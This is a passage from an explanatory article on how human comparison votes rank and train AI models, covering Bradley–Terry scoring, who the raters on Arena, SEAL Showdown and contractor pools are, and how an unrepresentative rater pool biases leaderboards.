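# Unrepresentative Raters in Human Comparisons of AI Models

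## How human votes rank and select AI models

One common way to find out which of two AI models is better is to have a person type a request and pick the answer they prefer. Each choice is a comparison vote, and the person who makes it is a rater. Raters may be volunteers on a public website, paid workers, specialists or ordinary chatbot users. Researchers and companies collect millions of these votes and use them to rank public models, choose between unreleased versions of a model, and train models to give answers that people like. But raters are seldom a fair sample of the people who will use the model, and a group with unusual tastes can produce a ranking that other people would not share.

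Votes became popular because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, add that fixed test questions can leak into a model's training data, which invalidates the test. They asked voters to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each out of ten, because choosing is easier and it is hard to get many different people to score by the same standard.

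### From a vote to a score

Arena, the website that Chiang and colleagues describe, is the best-known collector of comparison votes. It opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, visitors type a prompt of their own choosing and see answers from two models whose names are hidden. After they vote, the site reveals the names and draws a new pair of models for the next prompt. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair. The version that Chiang and colleagues describe also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the voter did not know which models were answering.

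The obvious way to turn votes into a ranking is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie counted as half. But a model that has mostly met weak opponents will have a flattering win rate, a problem that Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each AI model one score and predicts each vote from the difference of two scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

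P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A and B have equal scores, A's probability of winning is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model is therefore better evidence of strength than beating a weak one. Two models' scores are comparable even if voters never compared the models directly, as long as a chain of common opponents links them. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction.

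When LMSYS, the academic group behind Arena, announced the site in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Elo adjusts a rating after every game, so recent games weigh more. This suits a player who improves but not an AI model that stays the same. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order, as its *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) explains.

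The chess-like numbers survived the switch. On the 400-point scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and in general

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the higher-scoring model wins. A win rate of 57% is thus a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.57/0.43), or about 49 points. The site also adds a constant so that scores fall in a range that chess players would recognise. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic", and it does leave every prediction unchanged.

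Leaderboard gaps look larger in points than in predicted win rates. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of second place and 26 ahead of tenth. Those leads correspond to predicted win rates of 51% and about 54%. With margins this small, a fairly small change in what the raters like could reorder the top ten.

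### What developers do with the votes

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of human votes. Customers, journalists and the ranked companies read them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that these companies use such platforms to evaluate and design new models.

Developers also use human votes before release, in a process called variant selection. A developer makes several versions of a model and keeps the one that raters prefer. Some of this happens in-house and some on Arena, where unreleased models appear under codenames. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every developer test several variants this way. The site normally gathers at least 1,000 votes on a variant and privately gives the developer the result. Singh and colleagues counted as many as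 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena has told its voters that their preferences have changed which models get released.

Developers also use votes to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first use comparison votes to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers to a prompt raters would prefer. The reward model usually uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but it scores individual answers instead of whole AI models. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

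These uses carry different risks. Someone who distrusts a leaderboard can ignore it and try the models themselves. After variant selection, users can't try the versions that lost. Training on votes makes the raters' tastes part of how the chatbot writes for every user, and users aren't told whose tastes they were.

### Whose preferences the ranking stands for

The rater pool is the group whose votes enter a ranking or dataset. The target population is the group whose preferences the ranking is meant to represent, such as all adults in a country, the paying customers of one product, or hospital doctors. A ranking can represent one target population well and another poorly, so calling a rater pool "unrepresentative" means little without naming the target population.

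Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, put the idea into symbols. Each user i gets some benefit uᵢ(t, m) from model m on task t, and each user has their own mix of tasks. Averaging over a user's tasks gives that user's overall benefit from the model, and averaging over users gives the number that the ranking should follow:

ū(m) = average over users i of uᵢ(m)

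The result depends on which users the average covers. Aiyer and Shao assume that voters are a random draw from the target population, which is a reasonable starting point for a theorem but describes few real rater pools. When voters' preferences differ from the target population's, the resulting error is selection bias. Differences in age or occupation cause this bias only if they go along with differences in preference.

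Who votes and what they ask are separate issues, though they are easy to confuse. Chiang and colleagues listed them as separate limits of their data. They expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and they warned that prompts typed into a chat website may not resemble the work that models do elsewhere. Prompts can change a result even when the judge stays the same. In one test, they had a single AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 percentage points.

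Live leaderboards rarely separate the effect of prompts from the effect of raters so cleanly. When Arena (2026) counts only the prompts about software and IT services, about a third of the total, Claude Opus 4.7 at its high setting rises from tenth to fifth and Claude Opus 5.5 falls from fifth to ninth. This filter probably changes the raters as well as the prompts, because the people who ask about software are unlikely to be the same mix as the people who ask for poems.

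Raters can also be careless, missing a factual error or clicking without reading. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of votes, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Even these careful judges agreed with each other only 79.4% of the time for one pair of models and 89.8% for another, mostly because some prompts had no right answer. The researchers attributed the crowd's further disagreement with these judges mainly to mistakes. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable raters can distort scores, and propose estimating each rater's reliability along with the quality of what they judge. Any such correction has trouble separating careless raters from careful ones with unusual tastes, since both disagree with the majority. Mistakes call for better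 raters, or fewer bad ones, but the target population may share the unusual tastes.

People most often take the number of votes as a sign of quality, and it does matter. It takes about 9,600 votes between two closely matched models to bring the 95% margin of error down to one percentage point, and the leader in November 2026 was ahead by only about that much. Huang and colleagues showed that very few votes can decide a close race. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change first place on Chatbot Arena. They chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so this is a worst case and not what random losses would do. Arena now calculates a range of possible ranks from the uncertainty in the scores and prints it beside each model's position.

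But that range only covers chance variation within the same rater pool. More votes from the same kind of people measure those people's preferences more precisely, but bring the ranking no closer to what anyone else prefers. Arena's FAQ is therefore right about reliability but not representativeness when it tells visitors that "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." A large dataset can also come from few people. Chiang and colleagues list one from Anthropic with 338,704 conversations and 143 users.

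### One score for everybody

The Bradley–Terry formula has a score for each AI model and nothing for the rater. Any disagreement between raters has to pass for chance.

Suppose that A beats B in 57% of votes. Every rater might find the two models close and pick A 57% of the time, or 57% of raters might always prefer A and 43% always prefer B. The formula gives A the same 49-point lead in both cases. In the first case, any large enough group of raters will put A ahead by about the same margin. In the second, raising the share of raters who prefer B from 43% to just over 50% would put B ahead. More generally, Aiyer and Shao point out that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a ranking that everyone shares.

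Collecting one vote each from more people would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce 57 votes for A in every 100. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise votes alone do not reveal the mix of tastes among raters, and that raters would have to rank three or more answers. Aiyer and Shao consider asking the same person to make the same comparison several times. They show that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the models get closer in quality. Their proof treats each repeat as an independent judgement, but a person would probably remember their earlier choice. Arena's early data also had few votes per person, with about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

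Differences in taste cause problems even when the rater pool matches the target population perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units on the formula's scale, and so pick it 88% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B by 4 units and pick it 98% of the time. A wins about 54% of all votes, but the average preference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B. Votes record which answer people prefer, but once a preference is strong, they barely reflect how strong it is. Data can't settle whether the majority's choice or the higher average benefit should win, because that is a question about values.

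Chiang and colleagues note that their confidence intervals can remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong about how people vote. The single score can then be defended as a sound summary of the votes this pool of raters cast on the prompts they submitted. But readers of a leaderboard want to know which model they or their customers would prefer, and developers who select or train a model on the votes assume that the ranking also holds for other people. It will if raters differ only by chance, and it may if their tastes differ in ways that don't change the order of the models.

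## Who casts the votes

Most comparison votes come from four groups of raters. Volunteers vote on Arena, developers pay contract workers to compare answers, researchers recruit specialists for their knowledge of a field, and some chat products occasionally ask users to choose between two answers. Outsiders know little about most of these people, and least about the Arena volunteers, whose votes produce the best-known ranking.

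### Volunteers on Arena

Arena's audience is large and growing fast. When it raised money in January 2026, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month. By the end of June, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors and a total of 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*. In October the company claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3 in *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*.

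Many of Arena's visitors never vote, because people can also use the site just to chat with a model. In early 2024 LMSYS estimated that over a million people had visited and about 90,000 had voted, or roughly one in eleven. The June 2026 totals show a similar pattern, with 700 million conversations and about one vote for every eight or nine of them. Even a full census of Arena's visitors would therefore not describe its raters. Visitors who vote are probably more interested in comparing models than those who don't.

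In 2024, LMSYS warned that it expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. It had not measured this, but the traffic fits. The site received one or two thousand votes on an ordinary day, with spikes when it added new models or updated the leaderboard, which is when people who follow AI news would visit.

The closest thing to a survey result is Angelopoulos's statement in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), that 25% of the people on the platform do software for a living. When the host asked how he knew, he said that Arena either surveys its users or analyses their prompts, and that about half of them were now logged in. He also warned of response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. Guessing occupations from prompts can also lead to errors, since a student asking about Python can look like a professional,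 while a professional asking for a soup recipe looks like any other user.

Angelopoulos offered the 25% as a sign of diversity, which it is compared with a site full of programmers. But software workers are a few per cent of adults even in rich countries, so they are heavily over-represented if the target population is the general public. For a company choosing a coding assistant, a quarter would be far too few. The figure also doesn't show whether the 2024 warning still holds, because enthusiasts can have any occupation, and an accountant who tries every new model on the evening it comes out is counted in the other 75%.

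Arena has published no breakdown of its voters by age, gender, education or country. Its FAQ describes a "diverse global community" of AI enthusiasts, students, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers. The count of 150 countries is not much more informative, since most votes could come from a handful of them. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%.

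Part of the reason is privacy. Arena tells visitors that it does not connect their prompts and votes to personally identifiable information, so anyone who analyses the votes has to guess who cast them. For some of its statistics, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* assumes that all votes within one continuous conversation generally came from one person and counts each conversation once, so someone who starts ten conversations would count ten times.

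The pool of voters also changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses Arena's votes to study whether people's standards rise, describes the voters as "a large and changing public". The newcomers of 2026 may be more like ordinary chatbot users than the first 90,000 voters were. That would make the leaderboard a better guide to public taste, but nobody outside the company can check whether the voters have changed in this way.

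Arena has no register of who may vote, and it invites visitors to vote as often as they like. Angelopoulos has compared it to a democracy, in which voting "is the mechanism that allows us to represent people", but elections have a register and allow each person one ballot, so officials and researchers can see which groups did not vote.

### Contract labellers

Developers who train a model on comparison votes need many votes, often on prompts they choose themselves, and can't wait for volunteers. They pay contractors, usually called labellers or annotators.

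OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives an unusually full early description of such a group. To help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of these were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. With so few respondents, one person shifts these percentages by about five points, and about half the contractors didn't answer. The researchers stated that the group did not represent everyone who would use their models.

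How OpenAI chose the labellers matters as much as where they came from. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well their rankings of answers agreed with those of OpenAI's researchers. A test like this weeds out people who click without reading, but also careful people whose preferences differ from the researchers', so the remaining pool has narrower tastes than the applicants as a whole.

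Other developers disclosed less. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million comparisons from contractors. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes tests that the annotators had to pass but gives little information about who they were. According to figures LMSYS compiled, the 143 contributors to Anthropic's 2022 dataset averaged about 2,370 conversations each. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had 13,500 contributors who averaged about five conversations each, and Arena's early voters averaged 2.7.

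Survey statisticians have a standard way to express what is lost when a few people supply most of the data. If n votes come from people who cast m votes each, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the votes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Suppose that ρ is 0.05, which would be a mild tendency for people to vote in character. Then 100,000 votes from 143 people are worth about 2,800 independent ones. The same number of votes at 2.7 per person is worth about 92,000. The value of ρ here is only an illustration, and the formula treats the raters as a random sample, which they are not. It does show why the number of people belongs next to the number of votes in any description of a dataset.

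The labelling workforce has since moved towards specialists. A generalist can say which of two emails reads better but may not know which of two tax calculations is right, and as models improved, more of their remaining mistakes were ones that take expertise to spot. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 people, mostly generalists, from its annotation team. The company said it would expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold. Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI all sell developers access to specialists. Scale AI offers investment bankers, portfolio managers and risk officers for work that includes "model preference ranking".

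Specialists are more likely than the generalists they replace to catch errors in their own field, but they are also further from the average user in education and occupation. This hardly matters if developers use a banker's votes only on questions about finance. But if developers also use those votes to train how long or how warm a model's answers should be, bankers influence how it talks to everybody.

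Few people seem to do this work as a steady full-time job. Scale AI wrote in April 2025 that Outlier, its platform for such work, had connected hundreds of thousands of people with paid tasks since 2023, and that they had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in total. That averages roughly a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per person over about two years.

### Experts recruited for evaluations

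Researchers who evaluate finished models also recruit experts, but in much smaller numbers. The qualification for being an expert varies by study and may be a job title, a degree, a test result or having the time to check an answer properly.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) documents its raters comparatively well. It ranks models on marketing ideas using the judgements of 678 participants, 656 of whom answered at least one optional question about themselves. Strategists and planners were the largest group, and others were marketers, copywriters, art directors, account managers and designers. More men than women took part, which the paper attributes to its recruitment channels and the industry's make-up. A small minority did not work in advertising or any other creative business.

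The researchers recalculated the ranking without those outsiders and found it essentially unchanged. This check is useful, and easy for anyone who has asked raters about themselves. But it doesn't test the effect of the surplus of men, who stayed in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the combined preferences may lean towards views more common among men. Ranking the models separately on men's and women's votes would test for this.

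*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer in Russian, used panels of experts and a panel of ordinary users. One hundred people answered its survey, many of them aged 25 to 34. The paper also profiles the experts on each panel. With a pool this small, profiles can be more informative than percentages because readers can judge whether the people were suited to the questions.

In 2024, LMSYS checked the crowd's votes against those of "experts", who were Berkeley graduate students using a search engine. Arena's visitors ask about everything from pet care to fleet management, and on questions outside their own subjects, the students were more patient than the crowd raters but no more expert.

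Only two students judged each pair of models, on 160 comparisons. When GPT-4 Turbo was compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one student gave it a win rate of 82.5% and the other, judging the same answers, gave it 89.4%. Such differences would largely average out across hundreds of judges, but with two the result depends on who happened to be available.

Arena has tried to get expert judgements without hiring anyone. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes Arena Expert, a ranking launched in November 2025 that includes only the hardest prompts "from expert users". Prompts do give some indication of expertise. Scale Labs studied the users of Scale's own leaderboard and found that doctors ask about clinical treatment while other people ask about fitness and self-diagnosis, and that legal and medical professionals ask a much higher share of difficult questions in their fields. But students ask hard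 questions because they don't know the answers, so asking one doesn't show that someone can judge the response.

### Users of a chat product

Scale opened its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025 as a rival to Arena, and has published much more about its voters than Arena has about its own. The voters are contributors on Outlier. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) explains that Scale gives them free use of Playground, an app where they can chat with models from many companies for their own purposes. The app occasionally offers users a comparison between two unlabelled answers, one from the model they were already talking to and one from a competitor. Users can decline before either answer appears. Voting is "voluntary and unpaid", Gu told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

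Scale verifies its users and limits each person to one account. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the following shares.

| Characteristic | Share of Showdown users |
|---|---|
| Continent | 32.3% in Asia, 25.0% in North America, 20.4% in Europe, 11.6% in South America, 8.6% in Africa, 2.1% in Oceania |
| Education | 21.3% "Graduate", 35.3% "Professional", 32.0% "College", 5.1% high school or less, 6.4% other |
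| Age | 23.2% aged 18–24, 35.0% aged 25–34, 22.0% aged 35–44, 12.4% aged 45–54, 7.4% aged 55 or over |
| Language of prompts | 64.8% English, 9.2% Spanish, 3.6% Japanese, 3.4% Portuguese, 2.3% Turkish, 1.9% French, 1.8% Italian, 1.5% Arabic, 1.4% Korean, 1.2% Indonesian, 9.0% other |

The users' median age is 31. People aged 55 and over make up 7.4% of the users, but a third or more of adults in most rich countries. The table omits gender and profession. Scale does record profession, and Scale Labs later found that it significantly affects the ranking. On coding tasks, for instance, software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models.

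Scale AI reports that 88.6% of Showdown users have a college degree and 56.6% an advanced or professional one. It took this information from résumés, and its own definitions don't quite fit that summary. "College" means currently enrolled in a college or university programme. "Professional" means having finished such a programme and working in a professional field, so an ordinary bachelor's degree is enough. "Graduate" includes people still working on a doctorate. By these definitions, 56.6% of users have finished at least a first degree, and another 32.0% are still students. But only 23.2% of users are under 25, so either Showdown has many older students or some graduates ended up in the college category. The pool is highly educated either way, but the exact share with degrees is uncertain.

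Scale AI describes these people as a broad audience of casual users, with no strong skew towards enthusiasts. Its evidence is that about 60% of them voted three times or fewer, and that people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of all votes. These figures show that no small group dominates the ranking, which is an advantage over a dataset from 143 people. But they are weak evidence of casual interest, because the app decides when to offer a comparison, and someone who spends all day with chatbots may have had only two offers. The prompts are better evidence, since only 12.4% were about coding and 4.0% about reasoning, and most of the rest were everyday questions, small talk and writing tasks.

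Gu calls Showdown's rankings "representative", in contrast to leaderboards that rely on hobbyists. Showdown's users come from over 100 countries and 200 professional domains, but they joined Outlier to earn money by training AI, which few AI users have done. Many will have spent hours grading answers against a client's guidelines, and may apply those standards in their own chats. They are fairly similar in age and education to the labellers OpenAI surveyed in 2022, which makes sense, since Scale recruited some of those labellers too.

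Scale also benefits commercially from a reputation for reaching a broad public, because it supplies developers with raters. Arena has the same interest because it sells evaluations to AI companies, and its annualised revenue passed $100 million in June 2026. Both companies' descriptions of their audiences may still be accurate, but figures about those audiences deserve more weight.

Both sites also attract people by offering free access to models. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investor research report, describes Arena as giving users free use of models in exchange for evaluations. Gu told Bloomberg that Showdown's contributors see the free access as a perk, because the models would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. This offer appeals to people who want several of the newest models and would rather not pay for them. People who are content with the free version of one chatbot,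 as much of the public is, have little reason to accept it.

### Compared with the people who use AI

Laid side by side, the pools are hard to compare, because each operator has reported different things.

| Rater pool | Age | Gender | Education | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | Not published | Not published | Not published | 25% work in software, by the company's estimate |
| InstructGPT labellers (19 people) | About 74% under 35 | 50% men, 44% women | 89% with a degree | Contract labelling |
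| *Creativity Benchmark* participants | Mostly working age | Mostly men | Not reported | Mostly marketing and advertising |
| Showdown users | Median 31; 7.4% aged 55 or over | Not in the published table | 57% to 89% with a degree, depending on the definition | AI training work, alongside many other professions |

These raters might represent a very large population. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT had nearly 800 million weekly users by August 2025. In Epoch's poll of registered voters in the United States, about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Google's Gemini. Arena's 5 million monthly users in January 2026 equal less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly total. That small share would not be a problem if they were a random sample, since pollsters manage with a few thousand people.

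The best evidence on who these users are comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which analysed ChatGPT's consumer accounts for OpenAI. Among adults who gave their age, people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages. About 4% of messages were about computer programming. Most conversations were requests for help with writing, practical guidance or information, according to a summary of the study in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% of the total.

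Showdown's users don't look especially young compared with these figures. People aged 18 to 24 make up 23.2% of them, and a pool matched to ChatGPT's messages might need more. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts messages, and young people may send more messages each. Still, the same pool can have too many young people to represent all adults and too few to represent the conversations people have with chatbots. A developer who wants to please its current users would then have to give young people's votes more weight, while a government department choosing a chatbot for pensioners would have to give them less.

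The mismatch is easier to see in occupation. Arena estimates that a quarter of its users write software for a living, and about a third of the prompts on its text leaderboard concern software and IT services, compared with the 4% of ChatGPT messages that are about programming. Some of that gap comes from how each study sorts its prompts, and some from programmers having moved to separate coding tools that Chatterji and colleagues did not cover. The gap is so large that neither is likely to explain all of it.

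The users of AI are also changing, as Arena's voters are. Chatterji and colleagues estimated the gender of ChatGPT's users from their first names. In the first months after launch, about 80% of the users whose names they could classify had typically masculine names. By June 2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine names. A rater pool that matched ChatGPT's users at the beginning of 2023 and stayed the same would have been badly out of date by mid-2025.

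## How a skewed group of raters changes a ranking

A rater pool with far too many young or technical people can still rank two models as the whole population would. Whether it does depends on how skewed the pool is and how much its groups disagree. A hypothetical example with two groups and two models shows how these two factors combine.

Suppose that people in technical jobs prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and everyone else prefers A in 45%. A voting site gets 80% of its votes from technical people. Its win rate for A is

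0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

and A takes first place. But only 10% of the people who will use the models have technical jobs. Their win rate for A would be

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 45% = 46.5%

so the users would put B first. Every voter was honest and careful, and the site counted correctly. On the 400-point scale, A is 49 points ahead on the site and 24 points behind among users. For comparison, Arena's whole top ten spanned 26 points.

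To get a general rule, call the technical share s in the pool and t among users, and call the two groups' win rates for A p₁ and p₂. The pool's win rate is s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂ and the users' is t·p₁ + (1 − t)·p₂. Subtracting the users' rate from the pool's leaves

bias = (s − t) × (p₁ − p₂)

In the example this is 0.7 × 15, or 10.5 percentage points. Because the two differences multiply, a very lopsided pool causes little bias if the groups nearly agree. With more than two groups, the bias is the sum, over all groups, of each group's surplus share in the pool times its win rate for A. Skews can then offset each other. A pool with too many programmers and too many students might give roughly the right result if programmers lean towards A and students towards B, but this can't be relied on.

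A and B tie when the technical share is one third, because 45% plus a third of 15 points is 50%. The order reverses only if one third lies between the pool's technical share and the users'. The example's 80% is deliberately extreme. Arena estimates that a quarter of its users work in software. If the pool were 25% technical and the users 5%, the bias would be 3 points, and both would rank B first. The 15-point difference between technical and non-technical people is also invented, and only experiments in which different people judge the same answers can measure the real difference.

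The rule also treats the voters from each group as typical of that group. But programmers who spend an evening comparing chatbots may like different answers from programmers who don't. Any such difference adds to the bias, and a table of the voters' occupations wouldn't show it.

### Why more votes do not help

Suppose the site has collected 100,000 votes, one from each person. The standard error of its win rate is

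√(0.57 × 0.43 / 100,000) = 0.16 percentage points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 56.7% to 57.3%. The users' true figure of 46.5% is 67 standard errors away. Ten times as many votes would make the interval about a third as wide and leave the 10.5-point bias where it was. A small sample would actually mislead people less. With 100 votes the interval would run from about 47% to 67%, and a careful reader would conclude that B might be ahead.

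The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of any sample average, however people came to be in the sample:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the target population that voted. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's preferences vary, and it is about 0.5 in a close contest if a preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0. The correlation ρ is between whether a person votes and whether they prefer A, calculated across the whole target population, including non-voters. It differs from the correlation between repeated votes by one person. If A's supporters are slightly more likely to vote, ρ is slightly above zero. The equation follows from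 algebra and assumes only that people's recorded votes are their real preferences.

Random sampling keeps ρ extremely small, typically around 1/√N in a population of N people, or 0.00003 for a billion. Self-selected voting has nothing to hold it down. To measure the damage, Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same average squared error. For a large population the answer is very nearly

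n_eff = f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

where n_eff is the effective sample size. Take a site with 5 million voters out of a billion users, so that f is 0.005, and let ρ also be 0.005. Then n_eff is about 200. The votes of 5 million people carry as much information about the users as those of 200 people picked at random, and the win rate is off by about 3.5 percentage points.

The value 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, which estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Nobody can calculate ρ from the responses alone, because everyone in the data responded. Pollsters can measure their error once the votes are counted, but a leaderboard has no equivalent result to check against,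 so 0.005 is only a plausible guess for a voting site.

Because n_eff rises with f, a growing site becomes more accurate, but only if ρ stays the same. If the site grows by attracting more of the same mix of people, ρ grows too and cancels the gain. In the two-group example, n_eff is roughly σ² divided by the squared bias, or 0.249/0.011, which is about 23 whether 100,000 people vote or 5 million. With 100,000 voters among a billion users, a ρ of just 0.002 produces the whole 10.5-point error. Reducing ρ helps more than collecting votes, since cutting it by 20% raises n_eff by more than half.

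Unlike preferences between chatbots, vaccinations have an official count that surveys can be checked against. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with government records. One survey of Facebook users had about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses had about 1,000 responses per round and stayed close to the official figure, which fell within the panel's 95% interval in 10 of 11 rounds.

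The vaccine surveys give only limited support to the idea that a ranking can be right when the scores are biased. A leaderboard's defenders might argue that only the order of the models matters, and that a bias could push all the scores the same way. Bradley and colleagues also ranked the US states by vaccination rate. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the national error was larger than ever.

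### When a skew is harmless and when it is not

A site could recruit all its raters at a programming conference and still rank models A and B correctly, if programmers prefer A as often as other people do.

The order also stays the same if every group agrees on it. Suppose technical people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and everyone else does 52% of the time. Any mix of the two groups will prefer A between 52% and 60% of the time, so A always ranks first. A site with too many technical raters will still exaggerate A's lead, which matters to someone deciding whether A is worth twice the price, though not to someone who only wants to know which model is better.

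A wide gap between two models also makes a skewed pool of raters less likely to reverse their order. With a bias of 10.5 percentage points, any model that wins more than 60.5% of the site's votes against another, a lead of 74 points on the 400-point scale, is also ahead among the users. So even a badly skewed pool is unlikely to rank a weak old model above a good new one.

The order at the top of a leaderboard changes more easily because the scores are closer. With the example's shares of 80% and 10%, Arena's top two models, 7 points apart, would swap places among users if the groups' win rates differed by about 1.5 percentage points. A difference of a little over 5 percentage points would reverse first and tenth. With the milder shares of 25% and 5%, the first swap would take a difference of 5 percentage points and the second 19. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the difference between the groups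 varies from pair to pair, so some change of order is likely even when most of the differences are small.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Close scores also make a ranking sensitive to a few votes, which is easy to mistake for selection bias. Huang and colleagues changed first place on Chatbot Arena by removing just two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%. In both votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

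Such upsets have a large effect because, when the Bradley–Terry model fits scores, each vote's pull is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If the scores give a leading model a 90% chance against a weak one, a win pulls its score up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. They may also have preferred the weaker model's answer.

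Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that reversing three well-chosen votes in the same data also changes first place. Randomly chosen changes barely affected the ranking as a whole. When the researchers required a challenger to lead by more than the margins of error, they needed on average 13 times as many changes. Readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied are therefore much less likely to be misled by a few changed votes, though it can still happen.

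A small share of the data can decide a ranking even when the pool of raters is representative. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on basketball results, which don't depend on anyone's taste, and removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. A ranking can also pass the test and still misrepresent what users prefer. In the two-group example, A has 57,000 votes and B has 43,000, so someone would have to delete more than 14,000 of A's votes to put B ahead. A random sample of users that split 50,001 to 49,999 would be far better evidence of those users' preferences, yet deleting three votes could reverse the result. If two models really do differ, collecting more votes makes their order harder to overturn but doesn't reduce selection bias.

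Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change first place on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. They think the experts and the questions probably explain why the ranking was this stable. But MT-bench ranked only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer, so the result doesn't show how much of the stability came from the raters.

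### One score for groups that disagree

The figure is 60% for technical people and 45% for everyone else, so the site's 57% describes neither group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the person whose tastes best explain all the votes, since those tastes may belong to nobody. This is fairly harmless with two models, because the one with more votes still gets the higher score, but with three or more, most voters may prefer a particular other model to the one with the highest score.

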